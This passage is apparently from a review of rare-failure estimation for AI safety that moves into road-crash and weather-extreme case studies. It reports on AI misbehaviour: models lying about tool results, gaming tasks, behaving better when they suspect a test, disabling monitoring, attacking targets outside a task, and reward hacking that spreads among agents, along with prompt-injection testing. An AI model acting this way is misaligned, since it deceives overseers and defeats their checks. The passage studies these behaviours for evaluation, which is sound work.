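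The second ranking suits a safety case better, but a method that usually overestimates does not give a 95% upper bound. The errors also varied across tokens, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the method. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds. One reason is that the activations their method finds may not correspond to any real text.

Importance sampling has to find at least one failure, and more computing power may not make that possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on a model's internal workings could estimate the probability of failures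 that no search can find.

### Rare events in whole texts

Wu and Hilton's rare event was a single token. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), describes how to steer partly written texts towards a property of the finished text. Wu and Hilton regard its methods as more advanced versions of their own importance sampling.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used techniques from statistical physics to study whole texts. They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained to write children's stories, writes something very hard to read. Their graded score was a readability index based on word and sentence length.

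They sampled from a tilted distribution, which multiplies each story's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favours high scores. They did this with ten strengths of tilt in each direction, then reweighted the stories to recover the original distribution.

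The team gave direct sampling the same number of tokens as the tilted runs, about 400 million, which was enough for 4.2 million stories. Direct sampling produced no stories in many parts of the far tail, while the tilted runs measured frequencies orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some of these tail estimates changed by nearly 100% when the team doubled the length of the runs, so they are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

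Many of the least readable texts were long strings of a repeated syllable rather than complicated stories, and the model assigned these strings a high probability. A curve fitted to the readability of ordinary stories would contain no information about this behaviour.

The method needs only generated text, provided that the tester can make the model continue a partly written answer. Dorman and colleagues estimate that analysing a single prompt takes about a billion tokens, a few seconds' worth of the traffic Google reported in 2025. If the behaviour is usually absent altogether, the tester must first construct a smooth score that rises as the output gets closer to showing the behaviour.

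### Comparison with a fitted tail

| Method | Access needed | How researchers checked it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail method | A graded score for each query | Up to 90,000 held-out queries | Kinds of query absent from the test |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 10,000 direct answers per request | Harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Gradients and exact input probabilities | 4.3 billion direct inputs | Inputs that the search does not find |
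| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Direct sampling in four cases | Failures far from the prompts it keeps |
| Dorman and colleagues | Generated text that the tester can cut and continue | 4.2 million direct stories | Texts that new endings rarely reach |

EVT needs the least access, since an analyst can apply it to any list of scores, and it gives an estimate for any probability, however small. The sampling methods can estimate failure rates only down to the level where they still find failures, but they can detect a change in the tail that a fitted curve would miss.

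RARETRAP's results for Qwen3-14B include such a change. With prompts built from the model's own vocabulary, 10% of answers exceeded 440 tokens and 1% exceeded 645. Even a heavy power-law tail through these two points would put the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens at about one in 100 billion, but RARETRAP's estimate was 3.3 in 1,000. About a third of the answers longer than 645 tokens reached 20,000, so these very long answers probably form a separate group. A test of 100 prompts would have a 72% chance of producing none of them.

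Even with these methods, evaluators still need representative inputs. Angell and colleagues measure the risk of a given request, not how often users will make it, and the other methods use a fixed prompt or artificial inputs.

### Combining the two

Importance sampling can measure the elicitation probability of each test query, and EVT can then extend the distribution of those probabilities to untested queries. Angell and colleagues, Dorman and colleagues, and Parulekar and Liu all suggest combining their methods with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but none of them did so.

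The combination would address a weakness of the original forecasts, most of which used the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling full answers took too much compute. In the earlier worked forecast, the ten riskiest test queries had elicitation probabilities between about one in a million and one in 10,000. Collecting 100 harmful answers to one of these queries by direct sampling would take between a million and 100 million samples. If importance sampling remains accurate at those probabilities, 500 samples per query might be enough, or 500,000 for all 1,000 test queries.

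Errors in the measured probabilities would carry over into the forecast. Suppose the altered model produces only one important kind of harmful answer, making every estimate ten times too low. The fitted line would look just as straight as before, but the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would fall from 0.017 to 0.003, and the forecast for the 1-in-a-billion query from 0.45 to 0.22.

Random errors have the opposite effect, because the ten highest estimates tend to be ones that chance has pushed up. An analyst can reduce this bias by drawing fresh samples for those ten queries before fitting the line. Fresh samples from the same altered model would not correct the underestimate, since they would miss the same harmful answers.

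## Comparing AI forecasts with deployed systems

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on held-out queries from the same source as the test queries, but a released model receives whatever its users send. The best evidence on how far test samples resemble real use comes from OpenAI, which compared misbehaviour rates measured before several releases with those measured afterwards.

### Replaying real conversations

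In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations with a released model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. Automatic graders check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The team uses the share of answers that show a behaviour as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, they run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

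This is direct counting. It doesn't use EVT, and it gives no estimate for behaviours too rare to appear in the sample.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary ChatGPT use. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered them before the release and revised them afterwards, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team made the other forecasts retrospectively.

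The comparison tests whether the replayed conversations resemble real use, but it cannot show whether the graders are right, because the same graders score both sets of answers. A grader that misses some kind of harm in one set will also miss it in the other.

### How close the forecasts came

The correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates was 0.91 across 60 pairs (20 behaviours for each of three releases). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 answers.

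| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

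Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this simple forecast. It did so for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The blind version had done somewhat better (p = 0.20). The team later corrected one of GPT-5.2's rates, which they had entered wrongly in a way that favoured the simulation.

The simulation was more useful when a rate changed a lot. In 13 cases, the rate for a category of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000. With other behaviours such as deception included, the simulation was right for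 84% of large changes. But a developer cannot know in advance which rates will change that much. Over all 27 changes in prohibited content, the simulation got 20 right and the usual test 16.

For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, so they cannot serve as upper bounds.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. The behaviour occurred hundreds of times, so the error did not come from extrapolation. A tail fitted to the same replays would have had the same error.

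### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that test the model and the users' messages match real use, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves real users, and they have since changed it.

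An error of this kind can push a tail estimate up or down. A developer can measure it by replaying a model already in use, as OpenAI did again before releasing GPT-5.6. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report published with the release, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 for GPT-5.5 replayed on its own conversations. The simulation alone can therefore introduce an error as large as the full forecast's typical error.

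The other source of error is a change in what users ask. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more within the life of a single model than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The variation suggests that the most recent conversations make the best sample, but the team sampled from a longer period.

In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested forecasts based on a sample several years old. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The conversations dated from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds had at most two user messages. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most a factor of 11. But for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were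 about 37 times as large as for the rest. If failures occur mainly in situations that an old sample lacks, an estimate from that sample will be too low.

### The smallest rate that replay can measure

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The study used about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. At a rate of one in 200,000, a sample of that size would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. If it contained none, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound at 3 in 200,000.

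New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common before an audit can reliably find them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would recognise any new type that appeared at least ten times in their audit of about 700,000 real conversations. They allowed for up to ten new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each type. To keep the chance of fewer than ten appearances that low, a type needs an expected count of 20, which is a rate of about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new type, but at a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

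The next table shows how far a tail fit would have to extend the replay results to reach lower rates.

| Rate per message | Orders of magnitude below the measurable limit | Cases a day at a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.7 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.7 | 1 |

A developer would have to extrapolate the results 5,000-fold to reach one in a billion, but Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations only up to 900-fold. EVT also can't be fitted to the published rates, because the replay study records only whether each answer showed a behaviour.

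Suppose the developer obtained a graded score for each of 200,000 replayed conversations, for example by estimating its elicitation probability, and fitted a GPD to the highest 1,000. If the fitted shape were zero, its standard error would be about 0.03. If the fitted curve gave a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding some score, raising the shape to the top of its 95% interval, with the scale held fixed, would increase that chance to about one in 10 million. This hundredfold uncertainty would exist even if the replayed conversations were perfectly representative. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating lower rates by replaying more of the conversations likely to cause misbehaviour, a form of importance sampling, but they have not tried it.

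### When a model recognises a test

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model responds to signs that it is being tested. To measure how obvious such signs are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often its reasoning during the work referred to how someone might grade or monitor it.

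| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The middle column measures what the model could tell when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The last column is more relevant to a safety estimate because it records what the model considered unprompted. On both measures, replayed conversations resembled real ones far more than the purpose-built tests did.

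Replay works less well for agents, because their tasks depend on files and services that the tester has to simulate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with another language model simulating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. When a judge saw the original and Astra's replay side by side, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

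In the replay, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for severe misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 tasks on the rate of such actions.

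If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, both the count and any tail fitted to the scores will be too low. The size of the error depends on which tasks the model suspects. If the 9.6% of tasks that Astra suspected were a random sample, and it behaved perfectly in them, the measured rate would be only about 10% too low. But it suspected about 5,200 tasks, roughly 150 times the number of severe flags. If these included most of the tasks that would lead the model to misbehave in real use, the true rate could be many times the measured one.

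A failure rate estimate can also be too high if the model believes the task is only an exercise, because it may then be careless with files or systems that it would otherwise protect. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the task, while often considering that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this suspicion had influenced the attacks.

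OpenAI also compared the two models on only those tasks in which neither model's output mentioned a possible test. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags, so stated suspicion probably does not explain the difference between the models. Astra's absolute rate could still be wrong, because the remaining tasks may be easier and a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Running the same tasks with and without the signs of a test would be a better check, because it would show how much those signs change the scores. Without such a check, a tail estimate applies only to the model's behaviour under test.

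### Cheating that spreads between agents

The calculations above treat each task as a separate draw, but agents that work together can influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this influence in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

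Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

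Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest, which left 191 under observation. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

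Copying from the planted agent cannot explain the early cases, because only its six neighbours, about 3% of the agents under observation, could have seen its work in the first round. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty, which suggests that a discouraging record is a further cause. Copying and reacting to the same record both make agents' failures dependent, so the difference matters little for a tail estimate.

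Testing agents one at a time gives too low a rate for agents in teams if one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Suppose that one in a million agents cheats when tested alone, and that in teams each cheat leads to an average of 0.9 others. Each original cheat then results in an average of ten cheats, including itself (1/(1 − 0.9)), so the rate in teams is one in 100,000. If each cheat leads to more than one other on average, cheating can keep spreading until there are no more agents to reach. Fitting a tail to lone agents' scores cannot show how much cheating will spread in teams.

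Testing agents in teams avoids that error but provides fewer independent observations than the number of agents suggests. The correction for families of similar prompts applies here too. With 191 agents in each of 12 networks and a correlation of 0.1 within a network, the 2,292 agents provide about as much information as 115 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the reported interval about four times too narrow. The failures would also cluster in time, as the extremal index describes, so a forecast of the average number per day would understate the worst days.

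A tester can allow for dependence among the agents in a team by treating the whole team as one observation, and can measure separately how often cheating starts and how far it spreads. Developers can also reduce the spread. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Warnings had much less effect once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

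No single correction factor would suit every system. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the network experiment. Vaid studied a behaviour that is common under the right conditions, in one kind of task, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that failures can be strongly dependent, but not how often a much rarer failure would start or spread in ordinary use.

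### Users who adapt and models that change

A replayed conversation keeps the user's words fixed, but real users respond to what a new model can do. Attackers look for requests that work, then repeat or share them. In the worked forecast for language models, the fitted line gave about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries. If an attacker found a prompt that elicits a harmful answer half the time, and copies of it made up one query in 10,000, those copies would add 50 harmful answers per million, nearly forty times the forecast. This increase would come entirely from the change in the mix of queries, since the model and its elicitation probabilities would be the same.

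Developers test separately against attackers who adapt. For Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read each answer and adjusted their next message, and the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of n attempts. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages, the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results measure resistance to particular attackers. Converting them into a failure rate in use would require knowing how many such attackers there are and how long they persist.

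Safeguards outside the model push the error the other way, toward forecasts that are too high. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecasts rates for the model alone and expects the actual rates to be lower because other systems also work to prevent prohibited answers. A developer can also block a successful attack after discovering it, which makes any earlier estimate too high for that attack.

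A model update can change the tail in either direction. The observed rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. In replays of coding tasks, severe misbehaviour appeared to become more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell by about half in Astra. A tail fitted to one model therefore cannot be used to bound the failure rate of the next, and the developer has to repeat the measurements for each version.

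Updating the measuring system can make a forecast impossible to check. OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the release in April 2026. By the time of GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old version of the simulation and its graders running until the results are in. It can also refit the tail to recent conversations, as Jones and colleagues suggest, and state the model version and period that each estimate covers. Refitting reveals a change in use only after it has begun, so the bound still won't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

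## Road crashes and record heat as checks on extrapolation

Execution-time and AI researchers can seldom check an extrapolated tail against the failures it should predict. Road engineers and climate scientists can do so more often, because police record crashes and weather stations keep measuring after an analyst has fitted a curve. Some extrapolations in these fields came close to the recorded number of events, one was more than fifty times too high, and others gave almost no chance to events that happened.

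### From near misses to crashes

Researchers who study junctions often score a near miss by its post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and another reaching it. They reverse the sign so that more dangerous near misses score higher. A gap of two seconds becomes −2, and a collision corresponds to zero. They then fit an extreme value distribution to the highest scores and calculate the probability of passing zero, without needing crash records. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does the same with time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course.

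*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) applied the method to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. According to their project report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed 16 junctions in Indiana for eight hours each and measured the gaps frame by frame. They dropped four that had too few short gaps. For the other 12, they took the one to three closest passes in each 15-minute block and fitted a curve that could shift with the number of short gaps in the block.

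The fitted curve gives the chance of a collision in one block. Four years contain about 70,600 daytime blocks, so if that chance is 1 in 10,000, the prediction is about seven crashes. This extrapolates to about 2,200 times the period of observation. The team compared the predictions with police records for 1997 to 2000, which they had not used in the fit. The table gives the results for seven of the junctions.

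| Junction | Recorded crashes | Predicted crashes | 95% interval for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87906 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| 87909 | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| 87915 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 97901 | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 97905 | 7 | 0.0 | 0 to 0.0 |
| 87907 | 3 | 0.0 | 0 to 0.0 |

Songchitruksa and Tarko count seven of the 12 predictions as consistent with the records because each lay within the 95% interval for the true crash rate. That count appears to include two junctions that each had one recorded crash and a prediction of zero. By their formula, one crash implies a true rate between 0.03 and 5.6, which excludes zero, so a strict count would be five. They also report a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and recorded crashes, leaving out junction 97903. The published figures give a correlation of 0.64 if junction 97901 is also left out.

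The intervals did worse as safety bounds. At three junctions the upper limit was practically zero, but police had recorded one, three and seven crashes. The shape parameters there were strongly negative, so the fitted distributions ended before reaching a collision. At junction 97905, the model estimated that the closest pass in four years would be 1.8 seconds, but there were seven crashes. It had rained during part of the filming, and the team suspects that drivers left larger gaps than usual.

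Most of the other intervals were too wide to be useful. In a simulation, three to six weeks of observation gave intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crash counts. The simulated gaps were independent and came from a fixed distribution, so a real road with changing weather may need longer observation.

More data would not necessarily have corrected the prediction of 387 crashes at junction 97903, where traffic often backed up. The model did not distinguish between a one-second gap left by a car creeping forward in a queue, which can involve little danger, and the same gap behind a driver who has run a red light, which is a near miss. The prediction remained far too high even after the team removed the slowest fifth of the passes.

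### A score that leads to the failure

A near-miss score is suitable for extrapolation only if it rises continuously as the situation gets closer to a crash, up to the crash itself, and if equal scores mean roughly equal danger. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that the method assumes the process is smooth enough to extend to levels nobody has observed.

Time to collision can break this rule. Suppose two cars are each one second from hitting a stationary vehicle. One is 2 metres away, moving at 2 metres per second, and the other is 20 metres away, moving at 20 metres per second. Stopping within a distance d from a speed v requires a deceleration of v²/(2d), which is 1 metre per second squared for the slow car and 10 for the fast one. If both cars can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, the slow car can stop easily but the fast one cannot stop in time.

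*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) uses the brake threat number for this purpose. This number is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the greatest deceleration the vehicle can achieve. It is 0.125 for the slow car and 1.25 for the fast one. Above 1, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

Estimates of collision frequency have depended on how closeness to a crash is measured. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) describes three studies of rear-end collisions, based on data from human drivers. The first compared a measure of closeness to the collision itself with a measure of closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. The second measure gave clearly different and more credible estimates. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*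 (2017) confirmed this on a larger field test.

That field test covered 250,000 kilometres. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson judged the estimates reasonable when compared with crash statistics. Counting crashes could have shown much less, since by the rule of three, 250,000 kilometres without a crash gives an upper bound of one crash per 83,000 kilometres.

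The estimate still depended on the threshold. When the team fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. The team attributed this to the drivers' training as test drivers. That is plausible, but a fitted tail that is too short could produce the same result. The studies also don't establish whether the method works for automated vehicles, which may come close to crashing in different ways. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) later applied the brake threat number to further field data from Volvo cars and chose the threshold automatically.

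Splitting estimates how often a rare failure occurs through a chain of likelier events. The exact scale of the measure matters less for splitting than for EVT, because splitting depends mainly on ranking the scenarios correctly, whereas EVT extrapolates from the measure's numerical values. Åsljung used splitting to estimate how often a simulated cruise control would crash when another car cut in, and every measure tried gave a result fairly close to the actual failure rate.

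For a language model, the elicitation probability of a query meets the condition because it is the chance of a harmful answer. A rudeness score would not meet it if the failure were the disclosure of dangerous information, because an answer can be extremely rude without disclosing any.

### The 2021 heatwave

With temperature, the score and the outcome are the same quantity, so this condition holds automatically, but the extrapolation can still fail. In late June 2021 a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke local records by several degrees, and officials attributed more than 900 excess deaths to it. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied the temperature on the hottest day of each year, averaged over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. It reached 39.7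 °C in 2021, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

According to *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023), two research teams had fitted extreme value distributions to station temperatures from before 2021, and the hottest temperatures of that year exceeded the upper limits of the fitted curves. The curves therefore gave those temperatures a probability of zero, even though the models allowed for a changing climate. E&E News' *Heat wave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change* quotes Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, a member of Philip's team, as saying, "Our standard methods of evaluation didn't work."

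Such an upper limit is very sensitive to the shape parameter. With an illustrative scale of 1.3 °C, the limit is 5.2 °C above the curve's position parameter if the shape is −0.25 and 8.7 °C above it if the shape is −0.15. Seventy yearly maxima are barely enough to distinguish the two shapes. An analyst who reports only the best-fitting curve therefore presents temperatures above an uncertain limit as impossible.

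Philip and colleagues assumed that the 2021 event belonged to the same distribution as earlier heatwaves and estimated that it would occur about once in 1,000 years in the current climate. E&E News reports that the researchers had to force the model to include the new temperatures. The revised estimate describes how rare the event may have been, but it does not test the method, because the researchers fitted the curve partly to that event.

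Researchers have offered several explanations for the failure. One is bad luck combined with short records. The Seattle series that Philip and colleagues used began in 1948 and the Portland series in 1938, so neither was likely to contain an event that occurs once in 1,000 years. A tree-ring study cited in *Explaining the unexplainable* supports the view that the event was very rare. It found that the region's 2021 summer temperatures were unprecedented in the last millennium.

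The model may also have been inadequate. *Explaining the unexplainable* revises the analysis by using extremal dependence, the tendency of extremes at different places to occur together. A curve fitted to one station does not use data from nearby stations about the same weather. Pooling stations adds limited information, however, because a single heatwave affects many of them at once.

A third possibility is that the heatwave had a different physical mechanism. Philip and colleagues accept that strong feedbacks could have amplified the heat. If so, the event would not belong to the same population as earlier ones, and their method should not be expected to work. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) attributes the heat to a strong ridge of high pressure, reinforced by heating within a storm over the North Pacific, and to intense sunshine, sinking air and winds from the land. Similar factors contributed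 to past heatwaves, but several of these factors were exceptionally strong in 2021. The similarity makes an entirely new mechanism less likely, but it does not rule out feedbacks that matter only at such extremes.

### Rainfall in Venezuela

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport on the Venezuelan coast, almost three times the previous record. Floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) asked whether a better analysis of the earlier rainfall would have given warning.

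*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) compares the return periods that different models give for this event. A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. The paper makes the same comparison for the water that Hurricane Mitch brought to Lake Managua in Nicaragua in 1998. All the figures in the table come from data that exclude the disaster.

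| Model | Venezuelan rainfall, 1999 (years) | Hurricane Mitch, 1998 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best fit | 17.6 million | 824,000 |
| Gumbel, allowing for parameter uncertainty | 2.2 million | 343,000 |
| GEV, best fit | 4,280 | 916 |
| GEV, allowing for parameter uncertainty | 660 | 311 |
| Daily rainfall, one season | 260 | – |
| Daily rainfall, two seasons | 130 | – |

The largest change came from estimating the shape parameter. The 2012 execution-time procedure and the Gumbel-tail method both fix it at zero. In Venezuela and Nicaragua, a shape of zero hid a heavy tail. In the Pacific Northwest it would have had the opposite effect, because it gives an exponential tail, which has no upper limit for a heatwave to exceed.

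The next change came from averaging over all the curves consistent with the data, weighted by their plausibility. Suppose three curves are equally plausible and put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 400. The average is about 1 in 1,100, nearly four times the middle estimate, because most of the risk comes from the most pessimistic curve, which would be left out if only the best-fitting curve were used.

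With daily data and two seasons, the return period of 130 years implies about a one in three chance of such rain within 50 years. This strongly supports Coles and Pericchi's argument that the event was foreseeable. However, they chose their model after the disaster and had not registered it as a forecast beforehand.

Cautious estimates can also be impractically high. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, Sisson and colleagues estimated the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years at 232 mm with the best Gumbel fit, and at 416 mm with the GEV and an allowance for uncertainty. At 1,000 years, the estimates were 312 mm and 1,404 mm. Hydrologists told them that such high levels might be physically unrealistic, and engineers may be unable to afford structures that withstand them.

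### Separating the mechanisms

Venezuela has wet and dry seasons, and a single curve for the whole year mixes their tails. Sisson and colleagues estimated the number of seasons from the rainfall before the disaster. They found an 87% probability of two seasons, a 12% probability of three, and almost no probability of just one. Separating the seasons halved the estimated return period. They could separate them because their record contained many days from each season.

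The Indiana team faced a similar mixture at the junction with long queues, but eight hours of film was too little data to fit separate curves to slow and fast traffic. If the 2021 heatwave arose from a mechanism absent from earlier years, it was a rare mode missing from the data, so separating the data would not have helped. Averaging over plausible curves would not have reliably covered it either, because every curve would still have described ordinary heatwaves.
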